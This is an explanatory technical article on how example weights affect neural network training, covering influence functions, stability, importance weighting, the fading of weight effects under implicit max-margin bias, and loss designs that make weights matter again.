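# How example weights change what a neural network learns: influence, reweighting and stability

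## Example weights and what it means to change them

A neural network learns from examples, each pairing an input with the output the network should give, such as a photograph with the label "cat" or a sentence with its translation. Ordinary training counts every example equally, but the person setting up the training can also give each example a weight, a number that multiplies its contribution to the quantity that training minimises. An example with weight 1 counts normally, one with weight 0.1 counts a tenth as much, and a weight of 0 removes the example from training.

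People change example weights either to train a network that behaves differently or to find out which examples an existing network depends on. For instance, a hospital whose records contain few cases of a rare disease may give those cases more weight so that they have enough effect on a network trained on the records. Both purposes require knowing how a trained network changes when the example weights change.

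### The weighted objective

A network is a function with many adjustable numbers inside it, its parameters, written together as θ. The loss on example i, written ℓᵢ(θ), measures how badly the network does on that example when its parameters are θ. When the output is a number, the loss is often the squared difference between the prediction and the correct answer. When the output is a category, it is usually the cross-entropy, which is minus the logarithm of the probability that the network gives to the correct category. With n examples and example weights w₁ to wₙ, training looks for parameters that make this sum small:

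L(θ, w) = w₁ℓ₁(θ) + w₂ℓ₂(θ) + … + wₙℓₙ(θ)

Machine-learning researchers often also use "weights" to mean a network's parameters, which training adjusts. Example weights belong to the data, one per example, and in the simplest case they stay fixed throughout training.

The usual training method is gradient descent. The gradient of the loss lists its slope with respect to each parameter, and each step of gradient descent moves the parameters a short way downhill, by an amount that the learning rate η controls. Because the full sum is expensive to compute, each step normally uses only a small batch of examples, a minibatch, and the method then goes by the name of stochastic gradient descent (SGD). The example weight enters each step as a multiplier on that example's gradient:

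θ ← θ − η × (sum over the minibatch of wᵢ∇ℓᵢ(θ))

The random seed is the number that fixes the random parts of a training run, mainly the starting parameters and the order of the minibatches. Two runs on the same data with different seeds generally produce somewhat different networks.

The Hessian is the matrix of second derivatives of the loss. It describes curvature, which is how fast the slope changes as the parameters move. A classifier divides the input space into regions, one for each category, and the decision boundary is the border between regions. The margin of an example is how far it lies on the correct side of that boundary. Interpolation means fitting every training example, so that training error is zero, which large networks can often do.

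### Training as a function of the example weights

Ilyas and Engstrom (2025), in *MAGIC*, collect the example weights into a vector w and treat the whole training procedure as a function A that maps w to trained parameters A(w). A second function φ maps the trained parameters to a single number of interest, such as the loss on one test photograph. The composition f(w) = φ(A(w)) gives that number as a function of the example weights. Linear regression has an explicit formula for f, but for a neural network, finding f at a new w generally means training again from the start.

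We can call f a function of w only if the seed is fixed. If the seed varies from run to run, the same w gives different outputs, and part of the difference between two networks comes from the seed rather than the data. Ilyas and Engstrom fix the starting parameters and the order of the data, so that each w has exactly one output. Without a fixed seed, we can still study the average of f over many seeds, but that average describes the training procedure and not any particular network.

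In this notation, ordinary training uses a vector of all ones, and setting an entry to zero removes that example. Several standard statistical procedures are also choices of w, and *A Swiss Army Infinitesimal Jackknife* (Giordano, Stephenson and colleagues, 2018) gives two cases. Leave-k-out cross-validation, which tests a model on data withheld from training, uses vectors with k zeros and ones elsewhere. The bootstrap, which estimates how much a result would vary with a fresh sample, draws n examples with replacement, and each example's weight is the number of times it was drawn.

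Giving an example weight 2 changes the objective L in the same way as including the example in the dataset twice, since 2ℓᵢ = ℓᵢ + ℓᵢ. But one gradient descent step on an example with weight 2 generally differs from two steps with weight 1, as Karampatziakis and Langford (2010) point out in *Online Importance Weight Aware Updates*. Suppose a model's only parameter is its prediction, which is currently 0 when the correct answer is 1. With loss ½(prediction − answer)² and learning rate 0.6, two ordinary steps take the prediction to 0.6 and then to 0.84, while one step with the gradient doubled takes it to 1.2, past the answer. The second ordinary step is smaller because the first has already reduced the error, and doubling the gradient doesn't account for this. The discrepancy grows with the example weight. It is one reason reweighting can behave differently from resampling, in which the training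 procedure draws some examples more often instead of multiplying their loss.

### Small changes, removals and worst cases

"Changing the example weights" can mean an infinitesimal change to one of them, the removal of one or more examples, or the most damaging change within some limit. The three can give quite different answers, even in a model with a single parameter.

For the numbers 1, 2, 3 and 10, with loss ½(θ − xᵢ)² on each, the θ that minimises the weighted sum of losses is the weighted mean, (w₁x₁ + … + w₄x₄)/(w₁ + … + w₄). When all the weights are 1, the mean is 4. The derivative of the mean with respect to one point's weight is an example of an influence function, the derivative of a trained model's output with respect to an example weight. It equals the point's value minus the mean, divided by the total weight, which for the last point is (10 − 4)/4 = 1.5. Lowering that point's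 weight from 1 to 0.99 therefore lowers the mean by about 0.015. If the mean changed linearly with the weight, lowering the weight to 0 would lower the mean by 1.5.

Removing the 10 lowers the mean by 2, from 4 to 2, rather than by the 1.5 that the derivative suggests. The slope increases as the point's weight falls, because the total weight shrinks and the mean moves further from 10. By the time the weight reaches 0, the slope is 8/3, or about 2.67. The difference between the estimate and the actual change depends on the point's share of the total weight. Here that share is a quarter, and dividing 1.5 by 1 − ¼ gives exactly 2. When weight is added, the derivative overestimates the change, so duplicating the 10 raises the mean by only 1.2.

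The same correction applies beyond averages. Rubinstein and Hopkins (2025), in *Rescaled Influence Functions*, trace the error to the Hessian. In the example above, the Hessian is the total weight, so the derivative divides by 4, whereas removal leaves a Hessian of 3. For a family of models that includes logistic regression (a standard linear classifier), they multiply the derivative by 1/(1 − hᵢ), where hᵢ is the example's leverage, a measure of how much of the relevant curvature the example supplies. For the mean, leverage is the example's share of the total weight. The correction is exact for the mean but approximate for logistic regression, because there the curvature also changes as the parameters move. The correction is small when examples far outnumber parameters, but it can be large when the two numbers are comparable. In their tests on image, text and sound data, the uncorrected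 derivative typically underestimated the effect of removal.

The derivative with respect to an example's weight is useful in its own right, not only as an approximation to the effect of removing the example. Cook (1986), in *Assessment of Local Influence*, compares two data points in a linear regression. Removing either one would shift the fitted values by the same amount, but a slight change in weight has a much larger effect for the second point than for the first. The curvatures he reports correspond to leverages of 0.95 for the first point and 0.01 for the second, so extrapolating from the derivative would recover only 5% of the effect of removing the first point, but 99% for the second. Removal is the natural test for a point that may be a gross error, whereas a small change in weight corresponds to having slightly misjudged how noisy the point is.

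Finding the worst case requires a search. Suppose we can remove two values from 1, 2, 3 and 10 and want to lower the mean as far as possible. Removing 10 and 3 is best, and leaves a mean of 1.5. The derivatives at the starting point do not show this, because the derivative for 3 is (3 − 4)/4 = −0.25, which means that removing 3 on its own raises the mean. Removing 3 lowers the mean only after 10 has been removed.

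With four numbers, we can try every pair. Broderick, Giordano and Meager (2020), in *An Automatic Finite-Sample Robustness Metric*, calculate that trying every way of dropping 4 observations from 400 would take over a billion analyses, or more than 33 years at one second each. Instead, they rank the observations by derivative, drop the ones with the largest predicted effect, and rerun the analysis without them. The rerun gives the actual effect of dropping those observations, which is a guaranteed lower bound on the worst case. It doesn't give an upper bound, as the four-number example shows.

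Broderick and colleagues applied the method to several published economics studies. In one, a trial of small loans in Mexico covering about 16,500 households, the estimated effect of access to credit on household business profit was −4.55 dollars per two weeks (adjusted for purchasing power), with a standard error of 5.88. Removing a single household turned the estimate positive, at 0.4, but the original estimate was within one standard error of zero, so its sign was already uncertain. Removing 15 households had a more serious effect, changing the estimate to 7.03 with a standard error of 2.55, a statistically significant gain. They also show that this kind of sensitivity can occur without outliers or a wrong model, and that it does not disappear as the sample grows if the fraction removed stays the same. It depends mainly on how large the estimated effect is compared with the noise in the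 data.

### Three meanings of "stability"

Researchers use the word "stability" for at least three properties, and results about one of them do not automatically carry over to the others.

A trained network is stable under reweighting if its outputs change little when the example weights change. Reweighting sensitivity is the size of the change in outputs, and it depends on which of the three kinds of change is made to the example weights.

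Optimiser stability is about whether gradient descent stays near a solution. For the four numbers, each step multiplies the distance between θ and the mean by |1 − 4η|, where η is the learning rate and 4 is the Hessian. The distance shrinks if the learning rate is below 0.5 and grows at every step if it is above 0.5. Removing the 10 lowers the mean by 2 whatever the learning rate, so sensitivity to removing an example is a separate property. Example weights can affect both properties because they change the Hessian.

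Uniform stability of a training algorithm is a bound on how much the loss on any point can change when one training example is removed or replaced. The bound must hold for every possible dataset. For example, if the algorithm computes the mean of n numbers, each between 0 and 10, replacing one number can move the mean by at most 10/n, which limits the change in loss. Without limits on the numbers, no bound holds for every dataset, even if the numbers in a particular dataset are all small.

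### Where example weights come from

Much of the theory comes from robust statistics, which looks for estimates that a few bad observations cannot ruin. Hampel (1974), in *The Influence Curve and Its Role in Robust Estimation*, treated an estimate as a function of the data distribution and studied its first derivative. *On the adversarial robustness of robust estimators* (2018) gives this derivative as a limit: mix a small fraction ε of contamination at a point x into the distribution, divide the resulting change in the estimate by ε, and let ε shrink to zero. For the mean, the derivative is x minus the mean. In the earlier example it equals 6 at the point 10, which is the earlier derivative of 1.5 multiplied by the number of observations, four.

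The gross-error sensitivity is the largest absolute value of this curve over all x. It is infinite for the mean, since a far enough outlier can pull the mean anywhere. *Stability and Accuracy Trade-offs in Statistical Estimation* (2026) describes a version computed from the sample as a "local" form of worst-case stability, because it varies the replaced point while holding the rest of the dataset fixed. Uniform stability also allows the rest of the dataset to vary, so it is harder to achieve.

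The other main source is sampling. Suppose a survey wants to describe a population that is half urban and half rural, but 80% of its respondents live in cities. Giving each urban answer a weight of 0.5/0.8 = 0.625 and each rural answer a weight of 0.5/0.2 = 2.5 restores the balance. In general, if an observation x has probability p(x) in the sample and q(x) in the target population, the appropriate weight is the likelihood ratio q(x)/p(x). Averages weighted this way are correct for the target population in expectation, provided that everyone in that population had some chance of being sampled. Statisticians call this technique importance sampling and the weights importance weights.

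Kimura and Hino (2024), in *A Short Survey on Importance Weighting for Machine Learning*, describe how importance weighting applies to many machine-learning problems. In covariate shift, the mix of inputs differs between training and use, but the relation between input and label stays the same, so the ratio compares the probabilities of inputs. In target shift, also called label shift, the mix of labels differs, so the ratio compares the probabilities of labels. When some people were more likely than others to be included in the data, each person's weight is inversely proportional to their probability of selection. Practitioners handle class imbalance in a similar way. With 900 scans of healthy patients and 100 of sick ones, giving each sick patient's scan a weight of 9 gives the two groups equal total weight in the loss.

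A few very large importance weights can dominate the loss, and Kimura and Hino report that using the exact ratios as weights makes training unstable when data are scarce. One remedy is to raise each ratio to a power between 0 and 1. A power of ½ changes the survey's weights from 0.625 and 2.5 to about 0.79 and 1.58. This gives a steadier estimate but leaves part of the original bias.

All of this assumes that the example weights affect the model that training produces. Byrd and Lipton (2019), in *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?*, explain why they normally do when the model is too simple for its data. A straight line fitted to points on a curve has to miss some of them, and the weights determine which errors count most and therefore where the line goes. A network that interpolates its training set fits every point, so it doesn't have to trade some errors against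 others.

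## Why example weights lose their effect when a network fits all its training data

Two data points are enough to show how a large example weight can lose its effect. Put a positive example at x = +1 with weight 256, and a negative example at x = −1 with weight 1. The classifier computes a score, kx + b, and predicts "positive" when the score is above zero, so its decision boundary lies at x = −b/k. Let s be the score for a positive example and minus the score for a negative one, so that s is large when the classifier is confidently right. With the exponential loss e^(−s), the weighted loss is

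256e^(−(k + b)) + e^(−(k − b)) = e^(−k) × (256e^(−b) + e^b)

For any k, the best b makes the two terms in the bracket equal, so b is half of ln 256, or about 2.77. With equal weights, the best b would be 0 and the boundary would lie midway between the points. The extra weight therefore moves the boundary towards the negative example by 2.77/k. At k = 5 the boundary is at −0.55, more than halfway to the negative example. At k = 50 it is at −0.055, close to the midpoint.

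With b at its best value, the loss is 32e^(−k), which shrinks as k grows but never reaches a minimum, so gradient descent keeps increasing k. Because b stays near 2.77, the boundary drifts back towards 0. The drift is slow because each step raises k by an amount proportional to the loss, which keeps shrinking. k therefore grows like the logarithm of the number of steps, and reaching k = 50 takes more than 10¹⁹ times as many steps as reaching k = 5.

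Since ln 256 is about 5.5, 256e^(−s) is about e^(−(s − 5.5)). The heavily weighted example therefore acts like an ordinary example whose score is 5.5 lower. Once training has raised its score by an extra 5.5, it affects the parameters no more than an ordinary example does. That extra 5.5 becomes a smaller share of the score as the score grows, falling from about 69% of a score of 8 to 5.5% of a score of 100.

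Even after many steps, the score at x = +1 stays about 5.5 higher than it would be after the same number of steps with equal weights. Only the effect on the boundary's position, and so on the predicted class, fades.

### The maximum-margin boundary

The same thing happens with any number of points, provided that a linear classifier can separate the two classes. Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues (2017), in *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data*, study gradient descent on such data with losses that fall off exponentially, including the logistic loss and cross-entropy. They prove that, from any starting point and with a small enough learning rate, the parameters after t steps are

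θ(t) = θ̂ log t + ρ(t)

Here θ̂ is a fixed vector that defines the maximum-margin boundary, the separating boundary farthest from its nearest training points. For almost every dataset the remainder ρ(t) stays bounded, so the growing first term eventually determines the direction of θ(t) and therefore the boundary. Many other boundaries also separate the data, and the loss has no margin term. The preference for the widest margin comes from gradient descent and is an example of implicit bias.

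The proof depends on how quickly an exponential shrinks. Each example's share of the gradient is proportional to e^(−s), and the scores grow roughly in proportion to the examples' margins. Suppose one example has margin 1 and another has margin 1.5. When training has multiplied both by 20, their scores are 20 and 30, and the farther example contributes about 1/22,000 (e^(−10)) as much to the gradient as the nearer one. Giving the farther example a weight of 256 raises this fraction only to about 1/86, and it keeps falling as training continues. Eventually, nearly all of the gradient comes from the examples closest to the boundary, the support vectors, and θ̂ is a weighted combination of them.

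A large weight on a support vector does not move the boundary in the limit either. Soudry and colleagues show that, when the support vectors span the data, ρ(t) typically converges to a fixed vector. If s̃ᵢ is the amount this vector adds to the score of support vector i, and αᵢ is that example's coefficient in θ̂, then ηe^(−s̃ᵢ) = αᵢ, where η is the learning rate. Their theorem has no example weights, but adding a weight wᵢ multiplies the left side by wᵢ, so s̃ᵢ = ln(ηwᵢ/αᵢ). The weight therefore adds ln wᵢ to the constant part of the score and does not change the part that grows during training. This formula also gives 5.5 for the two points above.

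The maximum-margin boundary depends only on the examples' positions and labels. Changing a positive weight to another positive value changes neither, so the boundary stays the same.

The boundary converges much more slowly than the loss falls. The loss shrinks like 1/t, but the distance from the maximum-margin direction typically shrinks like 1/log t. Soudry and colleagues also trained a convolutional network on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes. Between epochs 50 and 4,000 (an epoch is one pass through the training data), the training loss fell from 0.1 to 0.00003, the norm of the last layer's parameters only doubled, from 13.6 to 27.5, and the error on held-out images fell from 12.4% to 8.9%. The boundary can therefore still be moving, and the example weights still losing their effect, when the training loss is near zero.

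### What the weights still do

Xu, Ye and Ruan (2021), in *Understanding the role of importance weighting for deep learning*, put example weights into the theory directly. For separable data and a linear classifier, they scale the weights to add up to 1 and assume that each lies between 1/M and M. They then state this bound:

distance from the maximum-margin direction ≲ (log n + KL(p\*‖w) + M) / (γ\* log t)

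The symbol ≲ means "at most, up to a constant factor", n is the number of examples and γ\* is the largest achievable margin. The vector p\* contains the support vectors' coefficients in the maximum-margin direction, scaled to add up to 1, with zeros for all other examples. KL is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which measures how far one set of proportions is from another and is zero when they match. The weights appear only in the numerator, so they can change how long convergence takes but not its limit or the 1/log t rate.

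In the two-point example p\* is (½, ½). Equal weights make the divergence zero, and weights of 256 and 1 make it about 2.1. The bound therefore suggests that training converges faster when the examples near the boundary have the most weight, and Xu and colleagues observed this in small experiments on generated data. The bound is weak evidence for this effect because an upper bound cannot show that one set of weights is faster than another, and because M has to be at least 257 in the two-point example, which is far larger than the divergence of 2.1. The proof in their appendix also does not fully prove the combined statement. It derives the 1/log t rate without the constants, and the constants only in a bound on the squared distance.

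Zhao and Thrampoulidis (2026) show what weights do before convergence in *Why Loss Re-weighting Works If You Stop Early*. They trained a small convolutional network on four classes of handwritten digits, two with 100 examples each and two with 10. With equal weights, the network learned to tell the two large classes apart by step 40, to separate large classes from small ones by step 150, and to tell the two small classes apart only at step 183. With weights inversely proportional to class size, it improved on all four classes together and had learned these distinctions by about step 70.

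A simplified model, with squared loss and a freely adjustable vector in place of each image, explains why the network learns to tell large classes apart before small ones. The time needed to learn a distinction is inversely proportional to a number that measures how strongly the distinction shows up in the labels. If the large classes are R times the size of the small ones, this number is about √R times larger for the distinction between large classes. With R = 10, the network learns that distinction in about a third of the time. Weights inversely proportional to the square root of class size make the times roughly equal. The model reaches the same final state with or without these weights because it can fit every label exactly.

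When a linear classifier cannot separate the data, weights have a permanent effect. Suppose the same input appears twice with opposite labels, and the positive copy has weight 256 and the negative has weight 1. Under the logistic loss, the best predicted probability of "positive" is 256/257, and further training does not change it. Xu and colleagues show that any dataset divides into a part that a linear classifier can separate and a part that it cannot. On the inseparable part, the weighted loss has a single finite minimum that depends on the weights. The parameters still grow without limit, but only in directions perpendicular to the inputs in the inseparable part, so this growth does not change those inputs' scores.

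Vo and Truong (2025), in *Understand the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning on Dataset Shift*, trained a logistic regression and a small neural network on two interlocking crescents of points, which no straight line separates. After 10,000 epochs, the logistic regression's boundary still depended on the class weights. The neural network separated the crescents completely, and its final predictions did not depend on the class weights.

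### Squared loss and very wide networks

The argument so far relies on scores that grow without limit. Squared loss reaches its minimum at finite scores, so the parameters stop growing, and weights lose their effect for a different reason. Zhai, Dan and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding Why Generalized Reweighting Does Not Improve Over ERM*, prove this first for linear models with more parameters than examples. ERM, or empirical risk minimisation, is ordinary training with equal weights. Their results also allow weights that change during training, as in group DRO, which gives more weight to groups with high loss.

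The theorem assumes that the inputs x₁ to xₙ are linearly independent, meaning that none is a linear combination of the others. The prediction for input xᵢ is the inner product of θ and xᵢ.

1. The gradient of the squared loss on example i is the prediction error multiplied by xᵢ. An example weight makes this vector longer or shorter but does not change the line along which it points.
2. Every training step therefore adds some combination of x₁ to xₙ to the parameters. However many steps training takes, the total change from the starting point is also a combination of these n vectors.
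3. Fitting all the examples exactly imposes n equations. Because the inputs are independent, exactly one combination of them satisfies all n equations.
4. If the training error goes to zero, the parameters must converge to that one solution. The weights affect the path to it but not the endpoint.

For example, take inputs (1, 0, 1) and (0, 1, 1) with correct answers 1 and 0. The parameters (1, 0, 0) fit both examples, and so do infinitely many others. But gradient descent from zero can reach only combinations of the two inputs, and the only combination that fits is two-thirds of the first minus one-third of the second, which is (⅔, −⅓, ⅓). Example weights of 256 and 1 therefore lead to the same parameters as equal weights.

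The endpoint depends on where training starts, because the starting parameters are added to the combination. By contrast, *Characterizing Implicit Bias in Terms of Optimization Geometry* (2018) points out that for cross-entropy on separable data, the limiting direction depends on neither the starting point nor the learning rate.

Zhai and colleagues assume a small enough learning rate and that each weight converges to a positive value, which guarantees that the training error goes to zero. An example with a weight of exactly zero gives the network no equation to satisfy, so removing an example can change the final network even though reducing its weight to 0.001 does not.

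In a test of the theorem on six images of handwritten digits, five zeros and a one, a linear model with 784 parameters learned the same parameter values under equal weights, fixed importance weights and group DRO. This test only demonstrates the theorem on data that satisfy its assumptions, so it gives no evidence about larger networks.

For neural networks, the proof approximates the output as a linear function of the parameters. This works when the network is very wide, because each parameter needs to move only slightly for the network to fit the data. The gradient of the output on each example, taken at the start of training, then replaces xᵢ in the span argument. Zhai and colleagues show that the approximation holds throughout training, even while the example weights change. They prove that, after long training from the same starting point, the outputs of the weighted and unweighted networks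 differ on any input of bounded size by at most a constant times the width to the power −¼. Halving this bound takes a network 16 times as wide, although they say that a faster rate, close to the power −½, can be proved.

Zhai and colleagues show that in very wide networks, a weak penalty on the size of the parameters (L2 regularisation) does little to restore the effect of the example weights, even though the solution of the penalised problem depends on them. With squared loss, if the penalised network still gets its training loss below ε, its outputs differ from those of ordinary unpenalised training by at most a constant times √ε, plus an error that shrinks to zero as the network gets wider. In their six-image test, all three methods reached the same parameters with a penalty coefficient of 0.1. They reached different parameters with a coefficient of 10, but the training loss no longer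 reached zero.

The corresponding result for classification is weaker. With the logistic loss, a penalised wide network whose training loss is below ε must agree with a fixed maximum-margin classifier, but only on inputs that this classifier places far enough from its boundary. This distance is proportional to 1/√(−ln 2ε), so it shrinks very slowly as ε falls. Reducing ε from 0.01 to 0.000001 only cuts it from about 0.51 to 0.28 times the constant of proportionality. The theorem therefore does not rule out that example weights matter for inputs near the boundary, even when the training loss is tiny.

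### Cats, dogs and paraphrases

Byrd and Lipton tested whether the effect fades in ordinary neural networks, which none of these theorems fully covers. In their main experiment, they trained a convolutional network to tell cats from dogs, using 5,000 CIFAR-10 images of each. They reduced one class's weight by powers of two, giving 17 ratios from 256:1 to 1:256, and trained with SGD for 1,000 epochs with nine random seeds. They then recorded the fraction of images each network classified as dogs among test images of cats and dogs, images from the other eight classes, and random noise.

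Early in training, these fractions followed the weights closely. By the end, they had no clear relation to the weights on any of the three sets of images, and the networks' test accuracy was between 80% and 85%. The predictions became similar well after the networks had fitted the training set perfectly, and this took longest for the most extreme ratios.

The result also held for distinguishing cars from trucks, and for text. Byrd and Lipton fine-tuned BERT, a pretrained language model, to detect whether two sentences mean the same thing. With the more extreme weights, the fraction of pairs classified as paraphrases took over 100 epochs to settle. Practitioners usually fine-tune BERT for three or four epochs, so many training runs end while the weights still have an effect.

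Byrd and Lipton also flipped the labels of 5% of the training images in each class. The weights still had little effect on the final predictions, because the network fitted the wrong labels too. They did this to test the possible objection that cats and dogs are distinct categories, so a good classifier should give the same answer under any weights.

Byrd and Lipton also compared predictions image by image, because networks can classify similar fractions of images as dogs without choosing the same images. They took a majority vote of the nine seeds at each of the 17 weight ratios, and on average 82% of these votes agreed on the label of a test image. Among individual networks trained with the same weight ratio but different seeds, 78% agreed. On images from the other eight classes, the figures were 74% and 71%.

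The two figures are not comparable, so they don't show that changing the weights matters less than changing the seed. A majority vote removes much of the variation between seeds, so votes should agree more often than individual networks do. If every network independently had a 78% chance of giving the usual label to each image, a vote of nine would give that label about 97% of the time. Real images vary in difficulty, which would lower this figure by an unknown amount. The 82% is therefore compatible with some remaining effect of the weights. A fair test would compare individual networks in both cases.

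Byrd and Lipton also varied the training method:

- **L2 regularisation**, with a coefficient of 0.001, restored part of the effect. They believe that the penalty stops the parameters from growing large enough for the support vectors to dominate the loss. In the two-point example, this would correspond to holding k down.
- **Dropout**, which switches off half of the hidden units at random during training, did not restore it. Dropout is also a form of regularisation, but it does not penalise large parameters.
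- **Batch normalisation**, which rescales the signals inside the network, left a visible effect after 1,000 epochs in a residual network. The effect vanished when they took batch normalisation out. They could not explain this, since the parameters of the last layer still grew large.
- **Subsampling**, which here means deleting some of the training images of one class, shifted predictions towards the other class. Giving the remaining images more weight to compensate did not restore the balance. Deleting images changes which points the boundary has to separate, and reweighting cannot put them back.

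Vo and Truong repeated the cats-and-dogs experiment on a smaller scale, with 500 epochs, three seeds and weight ratios from 128:1 to 1:128. Near epoch 230, the fraction of test images classified as dogs converged to about one half for all ratios. L2 regularisation again restored some of the weights' effect, but dropout did not. When they subsampled one class by up to 16 to 1, weighting did not correct the imbalance, and adding L2 regularisation did not help.

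They also tried to correct for covariate shift, but all three methods they compared had a validation accuracy of about 50% on a two-class task, which is no better than guessing, so we can't conclude anything about weights from this experiment. Their main result agrees with Byrd and Lipton's, but they used the same dataset and nearly the same network, so it checks the original finding more than it extends it.

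### What the theorems leave open

The theorems describe the limit of infinitely long training, and for deep networks they do not predict when the effect becomes negligible. Byrd and Lipton trained for 1,000 epochs, or 625,000 steps. The natural logarithm of 625,000 is about 13, while that of the heaviest weight, 256, is 5.5. If the scores had grown only as fast as log t, with a constant near one, the heaviest weights could still have had a visible effect at the end. The constants in a real network are unknown, and few test images may lie close enough to the boundary for a small shift to matter. Either way, the logarithmic theory does not by itself explain why the effect faded so soon.

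The maximum-margin result for linear classifiers has been extended to deep networks, but mostly to homogeneous ones, in which multiplying all the parameters by a number c multiplies the output by a fixed power of c. Networks with ReLU units (which replace negative values by zero) and no bias terms have this property. According to *The Implicit Bias of Adam and Muon on Smooth Homogeneous Neural Networks* (2026), Lyu and Li showed in 2019 that any direction the parameters approach must satisfy the Karush-Kuhn-Tucker conditions of the maximum-margin problem, which every well-behaved solution must meet. *Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent for Non-Homogeneous Deep Networks* (2025) extends this to nearly homogeneous networks, including some with residual connections. Some experimental evidence also supports the extension to deep networks, as *Position* (2026) reports that Lyu and Li saw margins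 keep growing on two image datasets after the networks had fitted them.

Only one direction meets these conditions in a linear model, but many solutions can meet them in a deep network, including some that do not have the largest margin. The conditions do not involve the example weights, but the weights might still affect which of these solutions the network approaches during training. Xu and colleagues prove that, in homogeneous networks with a vanishingly weak penalty, the best solution has the same margin whatever the weights. However, gradient descent may not find the best solution, and two networks with equal margins on the training set can still make different predictions on new inputs.

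Very wide networks avoid this problem only because they behave like linear models whose features are fixed at the start of training. Ordinary networks learn their features, and the example weights can influence which features they learn early on. Even for very wide networks, the linear approximation fails under cross-entropy without regularisation, the case Byrd and Lipton mainly studied. The parameters then grow without limit and move too far from their starting point, which is why Zhai and colleagues prove their classification result for wide networks only with regularisation.

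Another gap is that the result for gradient descent does not hold for every optimiser. Soudry and colleagues give a small dataset on which Adam, which adapts the step size for each parameter, does not reach the same boundary as gradient descent. Byrd and Lipton still found that the effect of the weights faded with Adam. This suggests that the fading does not require convergence to that boundary, but the evidence is limited to one network and one pair of classes.

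## What makes example weights matter again

Example weights stop affecting a classifier's decision boundary when four conditions all hold: training continues indefinitely with no penalty on large parameters, the loss falls off exponentially and at the same rate for every example, the network can fit all the examples, and every weight is above zero. If any of these conditions fails, the weights can matter again.

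### Stopping the scores from growing

In the two-point example, weights of 256 and 1 move the boundary by 2.77/k, so the shift lasts if k stops growing. Adding a penalty of ½λk² to the loss stops this growth. With b at its best value, the penalised loss is 32e^(−k) + ½λk², which is smallest where ke^k = 32/λ. When λ is 0.1, k is about 4.3 and the boundary is at −0.64. Reducing λ to 0.001 moves the boundary to −0.34, and reducing it to 0.000001 moves it to −0.19.

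The final boundary therefore depends on both the penalty and the weights. Weights calculated only from class sizes don't reflect the penalty, so they may need tuning to give the right shift. Stopping early also keeps k finite, and the shift then depends on when training stops.

Wang, Chatterji and colleagues (2022), in *Is Importance Weighting Incompatible with Interpolating Classifiers?*, tested early stopping on networks trained to tell cats from dogs, with ten times as many cats as dogs in training and equal numbers in the test. With weighted cross-entropy, average accuracy was 57.8% after 400 epochs but 62.5% at the point where weighted validation accuracy was highest. On a second task, telling blonde from dark hair in photographs of celebrities, stopping early raised accuracy from 79.3% to 84.9%. They didn't report results for early stopping with equal weights, so we can't tell how much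 of the gain comes from the weights and how much from stopping early.

### A loss with a polynomial tail

Multiplying an exponential loss by 256 is equivalent to lowering the score by 5.5, which matters less and less as scores grow. If the loss is 1/s instead, multiplying it by 256 is equivalent to dividing the score by 256, and this matters just as much when the score is large. Wang and colleagues build on this difference with a loss that has a polynomial tail:

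ℓ(s) = 1/(s − β + 1)^α for s ≥ β

Here α is positive and sets how fast the tail falls. Below the threshold β, the loss can be any decreasing function that keeps the whole loss convex and smooth, such as a scaled logistic loss. For a linear classifier on separable data, they prove that gradient descent with a small enough learning rate converges to the direction that minimises

w₁/m₁^α + w₂/m₂^α + … + wₙ/mₙ^α

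among parameter vectors of length 1 that classify every example correctly, where mᵢ is the score of example i on the correct side. The weights remain in this expression, so they affect the limit as well as the path to it.

In the two-point example with α = 1, the positive example's score ends up 6.35 times the negative example's, and the boundary converges to −0.73. The ratio is only the cube root of 256 because a heavily weighted example soon reaches a high score, where its gradient is smaller.

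The same cube root appears in their analysis of imbalanced classes. They consider high-dimensional data in two clusters, with τ times as many examples in the larger class. The large class's share of the gradient is about τ/w^(1/3) times the small class's, where w is the weight on the small class. Balancing the two therefore takes a weight near τ³, rather than the usual importance weight τ. With that weight, the test error goes to zero as the sample and the dimension grow, if the cluster centres are far enough apart. In the same setting, the maximum-margin classifier has an error of at least 1/8 when the imbalance is severe.

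They then trained neural networks past the point of 100% training accuracy, with ten seeds per setting and α = 1. The table gives average test accuracy. "Stronger weights" means the usual weights raised to the power 3/2 for cats and dogs and to the power 2 for hair colour.

| Loss | Weights | Cats and dogs | Hair colour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | Equal | 60.5% | 79.6% |
| Cross-entropy | Usual | 57.8% | 79.3% |
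| Cross-entropy | Stronger | 57.4% | 78.7% |
| Polynomial | Equal | 56.4% | 78.5% |
| Polynomial | Usual | 60.4% | 80.7% |
| Polynomial | Stronger | 63.0% | 82.7% |

With the polynomial loss, stronger weights raised accuracy on both tasks. But with equal weights, this loss did worse than cross-entropy, so part of the gain only makes up for the drop in accuracy from switching losses. The best polynomial results beat ordinary cross-entropy by 2.5 and 3.1 percentage points.

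Under cross-entropy, accuracy on cats and dogs was 2.7 points lower with the usual weights. Wang and colleagues attribute this to variation between runs, but the difference is about three times its standard error, so the weights may still have had a harmful effect.

### Changing the required margin

Other methods keep the exponential tail but change how large a score each class needs. The vector-scaling loss of Kini, Oymak and colleagues (2021), in *Label-Imbalanced and Group-Sensitive Classification under Overparameterization*, includes three such adjustments, each with its own value for every class:

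ℓ(s) = ω log(1 + e^(ι − Δs))

The multiplier ω is an ordinary example weight, ι shifts the logit (the score before it is converted to a probability), and Δ rescales it. Logit adjustment uses the shift and leaves Δ at 1.

For large scores, the loss is close to ωe^ι × e^(−Δs), so adding 5.5 to ι has almost the same effect as multiplying ω by 256. But on examples that the network gets badly wrong, a weight of 256 makes the gradient with respect to the score up to 256 times as large, whereas a shift in ι cannot raise it above 1 when Δ = 1. A shift is therefore less likely to let a few mislabelled examples dominate training.

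Changing Δ has a lasting effect. Kini and colleagues prove that, for linear classifiers on separable data, as the parameters are allowed to grow larger, the best boundary approaches one whose margins depend on the ratio of the two classes' Δ values. The values of ω and ι don't affect which boundary it approaches. If the positive example in the two-point problem has Δ = ½ and the negative has Δ = 1, the positive example's score ends up twice the negative's in magnitude, and the boundary converges to −⅓.

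Early in training, a small scale factor Δ can hurt the class it is meant to help, because it also reduces that class's gradient. In the two-point problem with exponential loss, the boundary is at −⅓ + 0.46/k, so at k = 1 it is at +0.13, on the wrong side of the midpoint. Setting the shift ι to ln 2 for the positive example removes the 0.46/k term, which is why Kini and colleagues combine a shift with a scale factor.

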